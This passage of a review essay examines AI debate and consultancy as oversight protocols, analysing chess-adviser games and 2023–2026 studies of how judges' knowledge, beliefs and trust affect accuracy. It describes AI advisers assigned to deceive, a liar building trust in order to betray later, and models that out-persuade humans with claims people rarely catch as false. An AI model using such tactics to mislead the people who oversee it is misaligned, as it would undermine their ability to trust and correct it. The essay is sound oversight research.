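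Alex played the first game. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated Alex's strength at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale. The advisers were at about 1500 to 1600 and the computer opponent at perhaps 1200 to 1300. Alex won. Max, who was new to chess, played the second game with advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The computer's official rating there was 1400, which overstates its strength. Max lost by checkmate on move 34.

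| Player and move | Honest adviser | Liars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, move 17 | Did not object | One suggested a pawn advance | Alex played it, and it was his first big mistake |
| Alex, move 21 | Wanted an active queen move | One called that move a plot to trap the queen | Alex followed the liar, whose move turned out to be best |
| Alex, move 30 | Wanted to give up a pawn for a simple win | Distrusted the idea | Alex refused, but won anyway |
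| Max, move 17 | Strongly urged exchanging queens | Urged a knight move | Max followed the liars and kept his queen |
| Max, move 22 | Called taking a rook a horrible blunder | One urged taking it | Max took the rook and lost his queen |

Both players trusted a liar at important moments, but Alex's worst choice hurt him much less. He was also lucky. On move 21, the liar made up a danger to the queen to steer Alex to a weaker move, but computer analysis later showed that the danger was real. The same liar gave good advice for most of the game to build trust and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly after move 25 that the liar never got the chance.

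At the end, Alex thought it 70% likely that this liar was the honest adviser. Max was sure that one adviser was lying, and when he learned that there were two liars, he picked out the other with 90% confidence. Yet Alex won, while Max lost because he was running out of time and made a fatal move in a hurry.

### What the player's own strength changed

Alex decided to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, took agreement among all three as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky to him even when the advice for them was strong. He wrote that comparing suggested moves was much easier than finding good ones. This strategy requires a judge who can tell, at least roughly, whether a position is good.

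Max was a beginner, so his advisers could rarely discuss more than the next one or two moves with him. They argued about general strategy instead, where the honest adviser found it harder than the liars to justify his suggestions. Either side can easily cite general principles, and whether one applies usually depends on the details of the position. Max also misunderstood chess notation and twice, without being deceived, played a move that his advisers had not meant. Readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. Some thought that confusion is part of the real problem and that a good honest adviser should prevent it. Others thought that a test with a total beginner shows little, because nobody would give an important technical task to someone with no relevant skill.

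The two games fit the idea that a judge needs some minimum ability. But they differed in more than the player's strength, including the advisers, the gap between adviser and player, the opponent and the time pressure.

Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of how strong the evidence from one game is. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%, counting a draw as half a win. Alex would have been expected to score about that playing at his own level, and about 85% at his advisers' level. His win was therefore about nine times as likely if the advice raised him to their level as if it had no effect. This is decent evidence that the advice helped him, although it rests on Zane's rough estimates of everyone's strength and on an opponent that gave away material for nothing. Max's loss is similarly good evidence that he did not reach his advisers' level. Zane organized only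 these two games, which are too few to show how the benefit changes with a player's strength. If stronger players won 70% of such games and weaker ones 40%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 40 games with each kind of player. With four people spending two and a half hours on each game, that would be 800 hours of work.

### Debating a single chess move

Richard Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, wrote both sides of two chess debates and invited other forum users to judge them. In one, readers saw a finished debate about two possible moves. Those who chose the wrong move included players rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and about 1900 and 1450 on Chess.com. A player rated about 1400 on Chess.com leaned towards the right move. Another reader guessed correctly with 60% confidence because the right move looked like one that only a computer would find.

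Ability made no difference here, or seemed to do harm, for reasons specific to this debate. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength. The 2100-rated player was better at chess than Willis and called the honest side's main objection nonsense, but debate is meant for judges who know less than the honest debater. The 1400-rated player distrusted the side that left out some of the opponent's possible replies. That seems reasonable, but Willis had omitted some of those moves only to keep the text short.

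In the other debate, readers could ask questions. The 1450-rated player questioned both sides at length, then trusted the liar with 75% confidence and chose a move that turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. Willis pointed out that the player had never asked the honest side about the liar's central claims. The player concluded that the questioning had not justified 75% confidence, and said that once a line of play went three or more moves deep, the only option was to pick the more persuasive side. Like Max, this player could no longer check the arguments and judged them by how they sounded.

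### When the liars are too weak

In the coding pilots, and partly in Alex's game, the liars were not very good. This is a problem for any study of judge ability, because a judge's accuracy depends on the liar's skill as well as the judge's own. Almost any judge can catch a liar who says that 14 is less than 5. Against such liars, weak judges will do about as well as strong ones, which could easily make it seem that the protocol works whatever the judge's ability.

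Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people often used the same kind of evidence as the non-programmers. Participants answered hard questions after chatting with a language model. In 72 cases, they chose the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of those cases, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together by probing the model in different ways. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer in the chat. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

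AI systems have since become much better at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed almost 19,000 conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after discussing it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

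This suggests that dishonest consultants did badly in 2024 because the models were unwilling or unpractised, and that repeating the coding pilots with a current model willing to deceive would probably produce more wrong verdicts in consultancy. But policy questions have no correct answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask the models to lie. Convincing someone that a function returns 22 may be harder than changing their view of a policy, particularly if they can run through the code. Each conversation also had only one persuader, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, so the findings don't measure how well people judge when an equally persuasive opponent attacks every false claim.

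Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest a reason for keeping debaters' statements short. The models' persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims they make, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers held a model to the speed and message length of human debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. Judges with little knowledge of a subject can check few claims, so limits on length may protect them most. The 150-word limit in Khan's debates is about half the length of the unrestricted models' replies but almost three times the length of the restricted model's.

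The models were more persuasive than humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more, so knowledge gave only slight protection from the AI's extra persuasiveness. Because these figures compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general.

### Testing judges separately from the task

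Recchia and colleagues also measured their participants' ability separately, which the coding pilots did not do. In the first of their two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, with an odds ratio of 2.0, but stayed below the 75% that people would have reached by copying the model's direct answers, which were right on three of each person's four questions.

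After the main task, participants took four reasoning tests, so tiredness or discouragement could have affected their test scores. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with judging whether conclusions follow logically (0.15), and not significantly with the other two. Accuracy was also a very noisy measure, because each person answered only four questions. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would add a standard deviation of more than 20 points to their scores, and a correlation of 0.25 with the score would correspond to about 0.6 with true accuracy. The real spread is unknown, so reasoning ability may have mattered a good deal or very little. The correlations are also with accuracy rather than gain, so they don't show whether better reasoners benefited more from the chat.

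In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up, but these did not raise accuracy (73% with suggestions, 74% without). Self-reported experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not predict how much probability participants gave to the correct answers.

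This is weaker evidence against the value of expertise than it seems. The statistical model estimated a single effect for each kind of experience across all 48 questions, but only one of the four subjects was medical, so the questions where medical experience was no help would have diluted any advantage it gave on the medical ones. Participants' scores also had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, about what chance would produce over 48 questions. The questions varied far more in difficulty than the participants did in skill. Recruiting both doctors and lawyers, and comparing each group's gains on medical and legal questions, would test the effect of expertise much more directly.

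## Judges with prior beliefs about the claim or trust in the assistant

Most of the judges described so far had no prior opinion about the answer and no special reason to trust their adviser. People who oversee AI systems in practice will often have both. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias in 2018, and in 2025 two research groups published experiments on judges who had one or the other. One group's judges held strong views on COVID-19, and the other's knew that the AI assistant was right most of the time.

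Neither group sorted its judges by ability, but belief and trust also change accuracy, so they are easy to mistake for ability. Belief here means what a judge thinks about the subject before the protocol starts, and trust is how readily the judge accepts an adviser's word. Ability is how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, given the available evidence and arguments. A judge can be well informed but gullible, or hold odd beliefs but be good at spotting weak arguments.

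### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people online and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges had to say whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, or that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

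Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, during which the judge could ask questions, the judge answered again. Copies of GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. They could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation for the false side, but the judges saw only the arguments. Each protocol had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

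| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debate | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy after debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Gain from debate (points) | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Share of the gap to 100% closed | 19% | 18% |
| Odds ratio, debate | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy before consultancy | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| Gain from consultancy (points) | −7.5 | 5.0 |
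| Odds ratio, consultancy | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | 15.2 | 4.7 |

Mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost exactly the same from debate, by every measure, although Rahman and colleagues emphasize the last row and describe debate as helping mainstream judges most. Debate's lead over consultancy was as large as 15.2 points for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse than they had been on their own, while sceptics improved under both protocols.

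The two groups' measured gains from debate were equal, but the estimates are imprecise. If sessions were independent, the difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 5 points, so either group's true gain could be 9 points larger than the other's.

The two groups also started at nearly the same accuracy, so a person's opinion of vaccines is evidently a poor guide to whether they know that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. Because the groups had opposite beliefs about the subject but about equal knowledge of the claims, the experiment is useful for studying belief but poorly suited to comparing strong and weak judges.

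### Why consultancy hurt the mainstream judges

Rahman and colleagues break down the consultancies by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge already agreed with the consultant. Readers can use these counts to calculate how often judges ultimately sided with the consultant.

| Share of judges who ended up agreeing with the consultant | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
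| Before the conversation | 49% | 52% |
| After, all consultants | 78% | 67% |
| After, honest consultants | 86% | 82% |
| After, dishonest consultants | 71% | 53% |

Mainstream judges were only slightly more likely than sceptics to accept the truth, but much more likely to accept a falsehood. When judges began with the right answer and a dishonest consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official science also distrust a fluent AI that cites sources, but the researchers did not measure trust. With 34 people in each group, a few very trusting individuals could account for much of the difference.

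Rahman and colleagues also write that disagreement with the consultant often made judges resist, but by their own counts, 60% of the judges who disagreed with their consultant changed their answer.

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges keep right answers they already had. Mainstream judges corrected 43% of their wrong first answers in debate and 42% in consultancy, but they abandoned 13% of their right ones in debate and 36% in consultancy. Sceptics corrected 46% and abandoned 17% in debate, against 49% and 25% in consultancy. A judge who starts with the right answer needs someone to defend it against a persuasive adviser, and in a debate one of the debaters always does.

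Debate had better and more practised judges than consultancy, which weakens the comparison between the two protocols more than the comparison between believers and sceptics within debate. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. If the 17 judges left out had done a quarter of the consultancies and only guessed, the remaining judges would have been right in about 63% of consultancies, compared with 60% for all judges, and debate's overall lead would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 7. Practice could account for some of the remaining lead.

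The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at NeurIPS, adds claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

### How sure the judges were

Rahman and colleagues also grouped the sessions by the judge's confidence in the first answer. They report final accuracy and how often judges corrected or abandoned their answers, and the starting accuracies can be calculated from these.

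| Confidence in the first answer | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 57% → 77% | 49% → 56% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 56% → 67% | 55% → 56% |
| Strong (70–100) | 70% → 71% | 68% → 63% |

Debate raised the accuracy of unsure judges by 20 percentage points and that of confident judges by only about 1. Confident judges had less room to improve because they were right more often to begin with, but they also corrected only a third of their wrong answers in debate, compared with 62% for unsure judges.

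The confident judges include both people who know the answer and people who merely feel strongly about it. Debate can do little for those who are already right, and strong conviction may stop it from helping the others. The researchers did not separate the two groups, so the results don't establish that debate helps weak judges most, though they would suggest it if we treated confidence as a rough measure of ability.

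Debate also improved calibration, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy, where judges talked to a single adviser. Those judges became less accurate and more confident in many of their mistakes.

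### What the regressions control for

The researchers fitted three regression models of the log-odds that a judge's final verdict is correct. Each model includes the judge's belief group and self-rated experience with language models, plus a separate term for each judge, because every judge decided several cases.

The consultancy model also controls for political stance (conservative, liberal or moderate). In it, mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times those of sceptics (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10). The debate model instead controls for living in an urban, suburban or rural area, and its odds ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). The third model covers both protocols, controls only for experience with language models, and adds a term for whether the effect of belief differs between protocols. The estimated odds ratio for that term was 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74), meaning that mainstream judges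 did relatively better in debate, but the difference could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may equalize performance across belief groups. The estimates point that way, but the support is weak because the interval is also consistent with no effect. The researchers chose the control for residence partly by stepwise selection, which keeps the variables that fit the data best, so the consultancy and debate estimates come from models that differ in more than the protocol.

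More importantly, none of the models includes a measure of judge ability. The researchers knew each judge's education and could have estimated starting accuracy from each judge's first answers. Adding both to the models could show whether mainstream and sceptical judges with the same starting knowledge still did equally well in debate. The models also have no term for the claim, although some claims were surely easier than others.

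### Language models that imitate the judges

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and asked it to judge as that person. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and in 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%.

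The researchers conclude that persona judges might supervise advanced AI systems more reliably than people do. But they compared final accuracies, and a model trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19 may already know many of the answers. GPT-4o had also helped choose the claims. The persona was not the only difference between the consultancy prompts, because the persona version also instructed the judge to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address.

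The personas did not imitate individual people very well in debate either. The persona judges gave the same verdict as the corresponding person 66.1% of the time. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time if their errors were independent. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%. In consultancy, the persona raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. So the higher accuracy in debate is not evidence about what sceptical or mainstream people would do.

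### Believing that the assistant is usually right

Judges in consultancy face an adviser who is wrong half the time, whereas ordinary users face one that is usually right. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues used what they call open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. The researchers told judges that it was correct most of the time but not always.

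In the experiment with 192 people, participants gave the model's answer an average probability of 53% before talking to the model and 81% afterwards. They typically multiplied their odds on the answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them more cautious, and they multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were also more accurate than the other group on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the difference in gains was not statistically significant. Calibration was slightly worse with the arguments, which makes sense if the model is right three times in four, because doubting it is then usually a mistake. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies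 had no detectable effect.

Both groups would have done better by copying the model, so their problem was trusting it on the wrong questions rather than trusting it too much in general.

### Research that strengthened mistakes

In the longer experiment, the freelancers gave a probability for each question before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after researching the question online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. This also held for a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

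Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for anything the model had said. In one question, participants chose between two Lojban translations of an English sentence. GPT-4's explanation began by translating the opening phrase, "At the funeral, I", which is identical in both options. Participants who looked up this phrase would have found that GPT-4 had translated it correctly, but that wouldn't have helped them choose between the options.

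No group saw the same answers without being told that the model was usually right, so the experiments do not show how much this information contributed. People may defer to a fluent explanation regardless of what they are told about its source.

Ten other people answered the same questions using web searches alone. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%.

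One would expect this if trust in a shared adviser hides differences in ability. Anyone who copies GPT-4 scores 36 out of 48, however good they are at research, and people who mostly copy it score close to that. The assistant would then appear to have helped weak judges and held back strong ones. But the wider spread comes from only ten people, whom the researchers recruited separately from the randomized groups, so it may partly reflect who those people were.

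### Knowing when to defer

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment with a chat assistant. On the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The reanalysis suggests a simple strategy of answering when one knows the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says, rather than questioning it skilfully.

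A rough calculation shows that Bowman's participants could have reached about the MMLU score they did by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. If people either know an answer or guess, the participants knew about 43% of the answers unaided. Copying the model on the other 57%, with the model right on 57.2% of those, would have given them 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people recognize what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. Long conversations may also have lower accuracy simply because people talk longer about hard questions.

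On the QuALITY questions, the same strategy would have scored about 72%, and the participants scored 76.8%. They probably did better because they could check what the assistant said against the story.

Knowing when to defer to a model is a skill, but it depends on the judge knowing things the model does not. As models learn more, that advantage shrinks, and a judge with no other skill ends up copying the model. Recchia and colleagues add that a model's answer can influence judges who have not seen it. A judge deciding whether a highly capable system is telling the truth can often guess what it would say, and may start out inclined to believe that answer.

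### How belief and trust pass for ability

How much trust helps or hurts a judge depends on how often the adviser is right. The table gives the expected accuracy of four imaginary judges. The second and third judges decide whether to accept advice without regard to its quality. When they don't accept it, they give their own answer, which is right 60% of the time.

| Judge | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 75% of the time |
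|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 50% | 75% |
| Accepts 80% of advice | 52% | 72% |
| Accepts 20% of advice | 58% | 63% |
| Accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice | 70% | 75% |

The second and third judges are equally knowledgeable and equally bad at telling good advice from bad. The less trusting one appears to be the better judge by 6 points in consultancy, but the more trusting one appears better by 9 points when the adviser is usually right. Only the fourth judge can tell good advice from bad, which is obvious in consultancy. But when the adviser is right 75% of the time, the fourth judge scores the same as a judge who accepts all advice.

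The sceptics probably did better in consultancy partly because they accepted less advice. They also accepted advice from honest consultants 29 percentage points more often than advice from dishonest ones, compared with 15 points for mainstream judges. But the difference between those gaps, about 14 points, has a standard error of about 8 points even if all sessions were independent, so it is unclear whether the sceptics were really more discerning.

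Prior beliefs can also look like ability. If most of the claims in a test happen to agree with what a group already believes, its members will start with high accuracy and may keep it through any protocol by refusing to change their minds. The same people would look incompetent on claims chosen to contradict their beliefs. A dishonest consultant also lowers a stubborn judge's accuracy only a little, and this is easily mistaken for skill at resisting deception.

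Experimenters can avoid confusing trust in the assistant with discernment by reporting separately how often each judge accepts right and wrong advice, as the counts in Rahman's experiment allow. They can account for judges' prior beliefs by balancing them in advance, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments.

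## Misinformed judges, alone and in panels: five experiments of 2026

Rahman's sceptics distrusted official science, but before any debate they were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Carro and colleagues recruited people whose beliefs led them to wrong answers, so their experiments better test whether debate can help a judge who starts out less accurate than random guessing.

They wrote one true and one false general statement for each of ten little-known topics. On nuclear fusion, the true statement is that scientists have achieved controlled fusion in the laboratory, and the false one is that they have not. Each participant first chose between the two. Below, misinformed judges are participants who chose the false general statement, and informed judges are those who chose the true one.

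The participant then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One pair was about whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record of 59 megajoules of sustained energy or had never produced any plasma. The researchers wrote each false narrow statement to fit the false general one, so that a misinformed judge would tend to pick it, but only 67% of the first narrow answers agreed with the judge's general belief. Some pairs differed very little. In one, both statements gave the COVID-19 pandemic as a reason that work on images of black holes was interrupted, and the false one added a lack of scientific progress. No outside expert checked the statements.

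The judge answered the narrow question again after three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5. The argument came from a single consultant in one experiment and from two debaters in another. In a third, the second question was about a different narrow subject within the same topic. In the last two, judges read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it, either with other people or with two language models. The researchers recruited about 690 native English speakers through Prolific, told them not to look anything up, and kept 507 after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too fast.

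### What debate did for people

Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among the 92 people who only read a debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, yet their confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than the debate judges' 58 to 68.

Judges in consultancy changed a little over 40% of their answers whether those answers were right or wrong, abandoning 18 of 41 right ones and correcting 16 of 39 wrong ones. In debate, judges corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers and abandoned only 4 of 38 right ones.

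The 16-point rise is probably larger than a typical group would show. Judges in the two discussion experiments also read a debate on their own question and answered again before talking to anyone. The two groups started at 52.0% and 50.5%, and rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Combining all three groups gives 324 judges and a better estimate of a debate's effect.

| Judges | Number | Before | After | Gain (points) | Share of the gap to 100% closed | Odds ratio |
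|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 | 28% | 1.9 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Misinformed judges in those groups | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 22% | 2.0 |
| Informed judges in those groups | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 5.5 | 16% | 1.3 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 | −5% | 0.9 |

The combined odds ratio of 1.5 is close to the 1.4 that Rahman and colleagues found for debates on COVID-19. Both are far below the ratios of around 5 in the experiments with hidden stories.

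### Starting below chance

If a group scores 41% when guessing would give about 50%, either some of its members hold false beliefs or the group was unlucky. Debate could raise such a group's score to 50% merely by making people doubt their false beliefs, without showing them which answer is right.

The result for the 92 judges doesn't rule out that the debates only sowed doubt and left them guessing. Of the 92, 53 answered correctly, and 92 people tossing coins would land at least that far from an even split about one time in six. The combined result of 190 right answers out of 324 is stronger evidence against guessing, since coin tossing would almost never produce it. The informed judges' accuracy rose after they read a debate, which is further evidence that the debates carried real information. If the debates had only sowed doubt, their accuracy should have fallen towards 50%.

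Luck in the first answers may also explain part of the 92 judges' 16-point gain. If these judges were no different from the other two groups, their true starting accuracy was about 48%, and they would start as low as 41% about one time in ten. Regression to the mean could then account for up to 7 of the 16 points. That is an upper limit, because people who have guessed wrong and learned nothing new will often give the same answer again. The effect is much smaller for all 324 judges together, whose average would have risen only from 48.5% to 50% even if everyone had guessed both times.

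The experiments had no group that answered twice with nothing to read in between. Consultancy is the nearest substitute, but with only 80 judges the comparison is imprecise. Debate's gain in the combined groups was 12.7 points higher than consultancy's, with a standard error of about 8.

### Why the misinformed gained more

The misinformed judges gained more than the informed ones on all three measures. The 10.6-point difference, with a standard error of about 5.6, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Carro and colleagues call the pattern descriptive because no change within either belief group was significant after correction. The gap was wider in the debate-only experiment, where misinformed judges gained 24.4 points and informed judges gained 8.5. But the misinformed judges in that experiment were right only 20% of the time at the start, compared with 33% in the other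 four, so some of their gain is likely to be luck.

The misinformed judges gained more from the debate because they had more wrong answers to correct and few right ones to lose, not because they used it better. They corrected 34 of their 103 wrong answers (33%), while informed judges corrected 24 of 64 (38%). They also abandoned 28% of their right answers, compared with 12% for informed judges. General knowledge of the topic seems to have had little effect on whether judges corrected their mistakes, but it did help them keep their right answers.

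After the debate, the misinformed judges were still right only 44% of the time, while informed judges who had read nothing were right 65% of the time. Debate narrowed the gap between misinformed and informed judges from 37 points to 26, so it only partly substituted for knowledge. Training a model on the misinformed judges' verdicts would still reward false answers more often than true ones.

In the experiment that switched questions, misinformed judges who had read a debate on one narrow subject were right about another 48% of the time, up from 31% on the subject they answered first. Informed judges stayed about the same (73% and 71%). A debate about one fusion record may have convinced the misinformed judges that fusion works at all, which helped them with the next question. Neither change was significant, and the questions before and after were different.

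### Unsure judges

Carro and colleagues also compared judges by their confidence before the debate. Those with low confidence gained between 3.8 and 4.6 points more than the others, depending on the cutoff for low confidence. Rahman's unsure judges also gained more than confident ones, but the difference was much smaller and not significant. Detecting a 4-point difference reliably would take nearly 5,000 judges.

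Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge before the debate. In the debate-only experiment, misinformed judges started with an average confidence of 61 and informed judges with 55, though the informed judges were right three times as often. Confidence was more informative after the debate. Among the judges the researchers analysed, 61% of all verdicts were correct. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 made up 28% of the total, and 75% of these were correct. An overseer who could discard the rest would have a more accurate set of verdicts.

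### Eight models on the same questions

The researchers put the same kind of question to eight language models, which judged each debate twice, once with each side first. The table shows the models' results when they were not told what to believe, with people's results for comparison.

| Judge | Before | After | Gain (points) | Odds ratio | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
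| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 0.9 | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | 0.9 | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | 0.6 | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | 0.3 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 0.7 | | |
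| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 | 1.5 | 35% | 16% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall is just short of significance (p = 0.068), and its score fell slightly more in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Across the eight models, starting accuracy correlates strongly with the gain (0.76), but this is weak evidence that abler judges benefit more. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between the five large commercial models and the three small open ones, and among the large models it is only about 0.2. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started within 1.5 points of one another, yet one gained 5.6 points and another lost 6.3. Starting accuracy here mostly measures how many of these facts a model learned in training, which is a different ability from judging an argument about them.

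People reverse the pattern. They started lower than every model and gained more than any of them.

### Did the weaker models fail to correct themselves?

The five large models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers (37%), about the same share as people (35%), although the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests that people can use a debate and models can't. The models also abandoned only 5% of their right answers, compared with 16% for people. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they started with so few wrong answers that abandoning even a small share of their right ones offset the corrections.

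If people had started with the models' advantage, at 85% correct, and changed their answers at the same rates as before, they would have ended at about 77%, a bigger fall than Claude Sonnet 4's. This exaggerates the fall, because many of the people's right answers were guesses, and a person who knows the answer is less likely to be talked out of it. But the example shows that a protocol can help judges who start near 50% and harm judges who start near 85%, even if both groups are equally good at judging.

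Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models in Khan's experiments had no access to the hidden stories, while most of the facts here had probably appeared in the models' training data.

The researchers also told each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that the models would start with the same beliefs as people. The next table gives accuracy before and after debate under those instructions.

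| Judge | True belief | False belief | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |
| People | 65% → 70% | 28% → 44% | 48% → 59% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points, about the same as the people did, and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Both gains were significant. With starting accuracy equalized, two of the five large models benefited from debate. GPT-5.2 was the only large model to gain significantly when it could use its own knowledge, but it became much less accurate when it had the false belief.

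This is weak evidence about misinformed judges, because the models were role-playing. They were told to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not on what they knew, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see which side was right. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may conflict.

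### The small models and the order of the arguments

The title fits the three small models better. The researchers tried six ways of setting the models' beliefs, including no instruction, and average accuracy fell after debate in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method.

Much of the damage came from the order in which the models read the two sides. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. It therefore chose the first argument about 70% of the time in both cases, and slightly less often when that argument was correct. After the debate, Gemma's answers reflected a preference for the first speaker instead of its prior knowledge. Llama also favored the first side but showed some ability to judge, choosing that side 83% of the time when it was correct and 58% when it was not. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant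 effect of order.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, while the small models are too weak to evaluate its arguments. The small models fit this account, but GPT-5.2 does not. It is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have gained even less, but it gained the most. The researchers did not vary the gap deliberately, and they call the interpretation tentative.

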